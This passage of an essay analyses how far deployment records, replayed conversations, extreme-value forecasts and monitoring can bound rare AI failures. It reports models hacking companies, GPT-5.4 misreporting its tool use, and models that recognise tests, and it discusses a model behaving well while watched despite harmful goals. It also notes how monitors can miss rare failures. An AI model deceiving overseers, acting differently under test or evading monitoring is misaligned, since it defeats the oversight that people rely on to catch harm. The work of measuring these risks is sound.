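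How much evidence a few weeks of public use provides depends on the type of failure. If a model were inclined to insult people, millions of ordinary conversations would soon reveal it. But a model can commit sabotage only when it has an opportunity, and ordinary use may offer few. Suppose that a billion messages include only 200 tasks in which the model could have done serious damage, and that it behaved well in all of them. We could then conclude with 95% confidence only that it misbehaves in fewer than about 1.5% of such tasks.

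### Failures that nobody noticed

A clean record may also mean that nobody looked closely enough. In August 2026, members of the US Congress wrote to Anthropic about three incidents in which, according to their letter (Rep. Casar's office, 2026), its models hacked companies without Anthropic's knowledge. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office referred to 141,006 runs that Anthropic had reviewed and asked whether the company could now affirm that there were no other incidents.

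Before anyone knew of the incidents, an assessor might have counted those runs as 141,006 successes, which would support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 47,000 at 95% confidence. With three failures, the bound is about 1 in 18,000. The two bounds differ by less than a factor of three, but someone relying on the first would have believed that no such incident had ever occurred.

The record may also cover a different product from the one people assume. Anthropic has filters that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters were missing from one large group of chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. An assessor who wants to know how the model behaves with its filters has to exclude those chats, and can do so only if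 somebody has noticed that the filters were missing.

### Rare failures in a billion conversations

Suppose a developer reviews a million conversations and finds no case of a dangerous behaviour. By the usual formula, the developer can be 95% confident that the behaviour occurs in fewer than 3 conversations in a million. That allows up to about 3,000 cases in a billion conversations. If the true rate is 1 in a million, there is a 37% chance that the review finds nothing, and the behaviour should occur about 1,000 times in the next billion conversations.

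The prediction that it will never occur is even weaker. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for future failure-free operation gives only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the next billion conversations contain no case. A provider as large as OpenAI can reach that volume very quickly.

Developers can learn more from a small sample by measuring how close each request came to causing a failure. A language model may refuse a request 99 times and comply on the hundredth, so a single refusal is weak evidence that it will always refuse. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each request produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. They then use the highest probabilities in the sample to predict the highest in a much larger one.

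They borrow their method from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the Gumbel shape, fits the score

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

where p is the elicitation probability. If S(ψ) is the share of requests with a score above ψ, then for high scores

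ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

This is a straight line. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend the line to rarer requests.

If p is written as 10⁻ᵏ, the k of the worst request shrinks by a fixed proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose that the most dangerous 1 in 100 requests have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million (k = 6), and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 have at least 1 in 10,000 (k = 4). Since k has fallen by a third, the method predicts a k of about 2.7 for the worst 1 in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst 1 in 100,000. A developer who has sent 1,000 requests would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 requests to succeed about once in 60 attempts.

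To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to the whole sample.

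Those results are useful but not precise. The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them missed by a factor of ten or less, the rest must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even a miss of this size made little absolute difference. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key term, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

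A deployment can be risky even if no single request is. If each of a million requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a dangerous answer, the model should give about ten dangerous answers, although repeating any one request a thousand times would probably produce none. Jones and colleagues also predict this combined risk from samples of 1,000, and their predictions are off by a factor of about 20 on average.

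All these forecasts assume that sampled and later requests come from the same distribution. The method therefore strengthens Premise 3 but assumes Premise 5. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the sample from past use or a small public trial, but they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their requests to the model and that users may put it to new uses. They also tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in volume. Forecasting from a thousand reviewed requests to a billion would cover a millionfold increase, a thousand times the largest they tested.

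### Different users

A new group of users may get worse results from an AI system even when the questions stay the same. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public. They randomly assigned each person to use either one of three language models or any other source the person liked. When given the scenarios directly, the models identified relevant conditions 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the control group who used other sources.

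The failure rate was about 5% for the models alone and at least 65% for people using them. The medical facts were the same, but a model tested alone received the full scenario, whereas a person chose which symptoms to mention and then had to decide what to do with the answer. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. A better score on the written scenarios would not show this, so newer models would also have to be tested with people.

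People using a model sometimes answer more accurately than the model does alone. *ChatBench* (2025) compares the two on questions from a standard test. With GPT-4o, people's accuracy was lower than the model's own on 57% of questions and higher on 15%. With Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, it was lower on 39% and higher on 44%. An assessor therefore can't predict how well a model's users will do by lowering its test score by a fixed amount.

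The outcome also depends on what users already know. In *ChatBench*, people who first answered a question alone and then used a model corrected 54% of their wrong answers, but changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. If those proportions held for everyone, a group that got 80% of questions right alone would get 83% right with the model, and a group that got 40% right alone would get 68% right. The second group would be wrong nearly twice as often as the first, with the same model and the same questions.

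### Longer conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), published after several cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. As a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might give a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an unsafe answer after many more messages.

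A record made up mostly of short conversations could easily hide this problem. Suppose the chance of an unsafe reply is 1 in 100,000 early in a conversation and 1 in 1,000 after the 200th message. If only 0.1% of messages come that late, the overall rate is about 1.1 in 100,000, barely above the early rate. If their share grows to 5%, the overall rate rises to about 6 in 100,000. The overall rate also doesn't show that the added risk falls on the relatively few people who talk to the chatbot at great length.

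Failures may also cluster within a conversation, so counting messages overstates how much evidence a few long conversations provide.

OpenAI has since changed ChatGPT, and *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced undesirable responses by 65% to 80%. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's figures also show that the updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. These results come from difficult cases, so they don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong. In a later update, OpenAI gave its models summaries of earlier safety-relevant context, which improved safe responses by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm. OpenAI still describes recognising risks that emerge gradually as a difficult, long-term challenge.

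Each of these repairs probably made ChatGPT safer, but an assessor can't count conversations from before a repair in the repaired version's record and can use them only to decide what to test.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

If a developer can't wait for a new model to build up its own record, it can test the model on conversations that people had with the old one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying information, cuts each one off after a message from the user, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. After release, OpenAI runs the same checks on real conversations with the new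 model to see how accurate the predictions were.

They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from the four GPT-5 deployments. For the last model, GPT-5.4, they fixed their final predictions after its release but before looking at the results, and later corrected some errors in the comparison figures. Most predictions across the releases were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

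OpenAI's usual alternative is a set of prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. Replaying ordinary conversations correctly predicted whether a kind of prohibited content would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by at least half. The difficult prompts did so in seven. Prompts chosen for their difficulty can expose weaknesses, but they are of little use for estimating how often those weaknesses matter in ordinary use.

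For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also tried a much simpler prediction, that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as it had been with the previous model. Replaying conversations was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds, but no more accurate overall. This gives some support to the argument from earlier deployment, since many of the rates hardly changed from one model to the next. But replaying conversations was more accurate for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least half, and developers mainly need forecasts for such changes.

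The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. To find the cause, they repeated the exercise with conversations from GPT-5.4's own period of use. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the real product. With the old conversations but a perfect copy of the real operating environment, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold.

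This is rare evidence about how much a real change of profile matters. The change in what people asked between two successive models altered the predicted rates by a factor of 2.5 at most. Much older conversations were still of some use. Predictions based on WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent conversations.

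But the study covered only 20 kinds of misbehaviour, over a few months, in a product that people used in much the same way throughout. The sample left out business accounts, programming agents and conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence about step changes in what a model can do. They also found that rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, perhaps partly because OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions during the deployment. This variation is a problem for Premise 4, which treats the chance of failure as constant.

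Replaying conversations can't reveal failures too rare to appear in the sample. With about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4, the researchers could rule out only new kinds of misbehaviour that occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. Even this assumed that their checks would notice anything that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour just below this limit could occur almost 30,000 times in a billion replies.

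Agents are harder to replay because the result of each action depends on files and services that have since changed, and running an unreleased model on the real ones could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. To replay the work of programming agents used by OpenAI's staff, Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools. When the simulator had little information, a judge mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of earlier tool results and read-only access to some services. The original run's records help less when the new model acts very differently, which is when a developer most needs to know what would happen.

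### When a model can tell a test from real use

Tests can predict behaviour in use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Suppose that a model takes a share t of test cases to be tests. Let f be its failure rate when it takes a case to be a test, and g its failure rate when it doesn't. The measured failure rate is then

tf + (1 − t)g.

If t is close to 1, the tests measure f and provide almost no information about g. For example, if f is zero and g is 1%, a set of tests that the model recognises 99% of the time gives a failure rate of 0.01%. In real use, if the model mistakes 5% of conversations for tests, the rate is 0.95%, or 95 times as high. More tests of the same kind would make the 0.01% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the rate in real use.

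Recognition causes no error if f and g are equal. The assessor therefore needs to know how often a model can tell testing from use, and how much its behaviour changes when it does.

Williams and colleagues measured the first of these for GPT-5.2. They asked separate copies of the model to classify conversations as tests or real use, and looked for signs in the reasoning that it writes before answering:

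| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about how it will be judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench (programming problems) | 100% | 0% | 29% |

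A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it while working, which explains why the first column is so much higher than the second. Obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions, made many of the tests easy to recognise. Replayed conversations were written by real people, so they lack most of these clues.

It is less clear how much models' behaviour changes when they recognise a test. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on its behaviour have so far been modest. OpenAI states that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some behavioural tests. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always mention this awareness in its reasoning, so counting explicit mentions underestimates how often it occurs.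 METR considered the problem serious enough to weaken the evidence about Opus 4.6 and asked for a deeper investigation.

Records of real use are valuable because they contain the situations that tests only imitate, but they don't remove the problem entirely. Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle have harmful goals and still behave well for many months because misbehaving would be too risky. Its record would look the same as a safe model's. Anthropic thinks this is very unlikely for models no more capable than Opus 4.6, but it bases that judgement on separate evidence about what those models can do.

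### Staged release and monitoring

Developers can limit the harm from a wrong prediction by releasing a model to a few people first and watching what happens. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its own staff, then to a small group of outside customers, and did not make it generally available. Each measure helps with some premises more than others:

| Premise | Staged release | Continued monitoring |
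|---|---|---|
| 1. Same system | The new model builds a record of its own | Can show whether an update has changed its behaviour |
| 2. Failures noticed | Developers can question a small group of users closely | Can find failures that users don't report |
| 3. Enough use | The record grows, but each new stage may be much larger | The record grows for as long as the system runs |
| 4. Independent failures at a constant rate | Little help | Can reveal clusters and changes over time |
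| 5. Same use | Holds only if later users and tasks resemble early ones | Can show a change after it has begun |

The speed of expansion matters more than the number of stages. If a system has had no failures so far, then at 95% confidence it could still have about 30 in a next stage with ten times as many tasks as its record. In a next stage with the same number of tasks as its record, it could have about three. These figures are the same however long the record is, so a developer that can tolerate a few failures but not dozens should expand slowly.

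Monitoring has a similar limit. Suppose a company closely reviews a random 1% of conversations, and its reviewers always recognise a certain dangerous behaviour. The behaviour would have to happen about 300 times before they had a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Automatic monitors can check every conversation, and Anthropic reports that monitoring inside the company caught rare cases of misbehaviour by Mythos 5.1. But a monitor has to recognise the failure, and somebody has to act before the failure does too much damage. Withdrawing a chatbot is enough to stop it being rude, but the company can't take back instructions for a weapon once someone has copied them.

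Neither measure makes early users representative. Staff at an AI company know how to word a request and are likely to notice a bad answer, whereas the people in the medical study struggled to get help from models that performed well when tested on their own. If early users rarely ask about their health, the records of their use will contain few health questions, and a developer would have to recruit members of the public to supply more.

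When a system gains new permissions, its past record can leave out the most dangerous things it can now do. Suppose a bookkeeper's agent has compared invoices with bank statements a million times without a serious error, and the company now allows it to pay the invoices as well. If payments make up 2% of its future tasks, the old record can't rule out a serious failure in every payment, and so in 2% of all tasks, because the agent has never made one. The company could have a person approve the first 300 payments. If the agent proposes all of them correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate for payments falls to about 1%, and the most that payments could add to its overall failure rate falls to about 0.02%.

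That may still be too high if one payment could empty the account, so the company might also cap the amount the agent can send. Once the person stops approving payments, suppliers who send false invoices have a reason to find out what the agent will accept. Few or none of the 300 approved payments would have involved such invoices.
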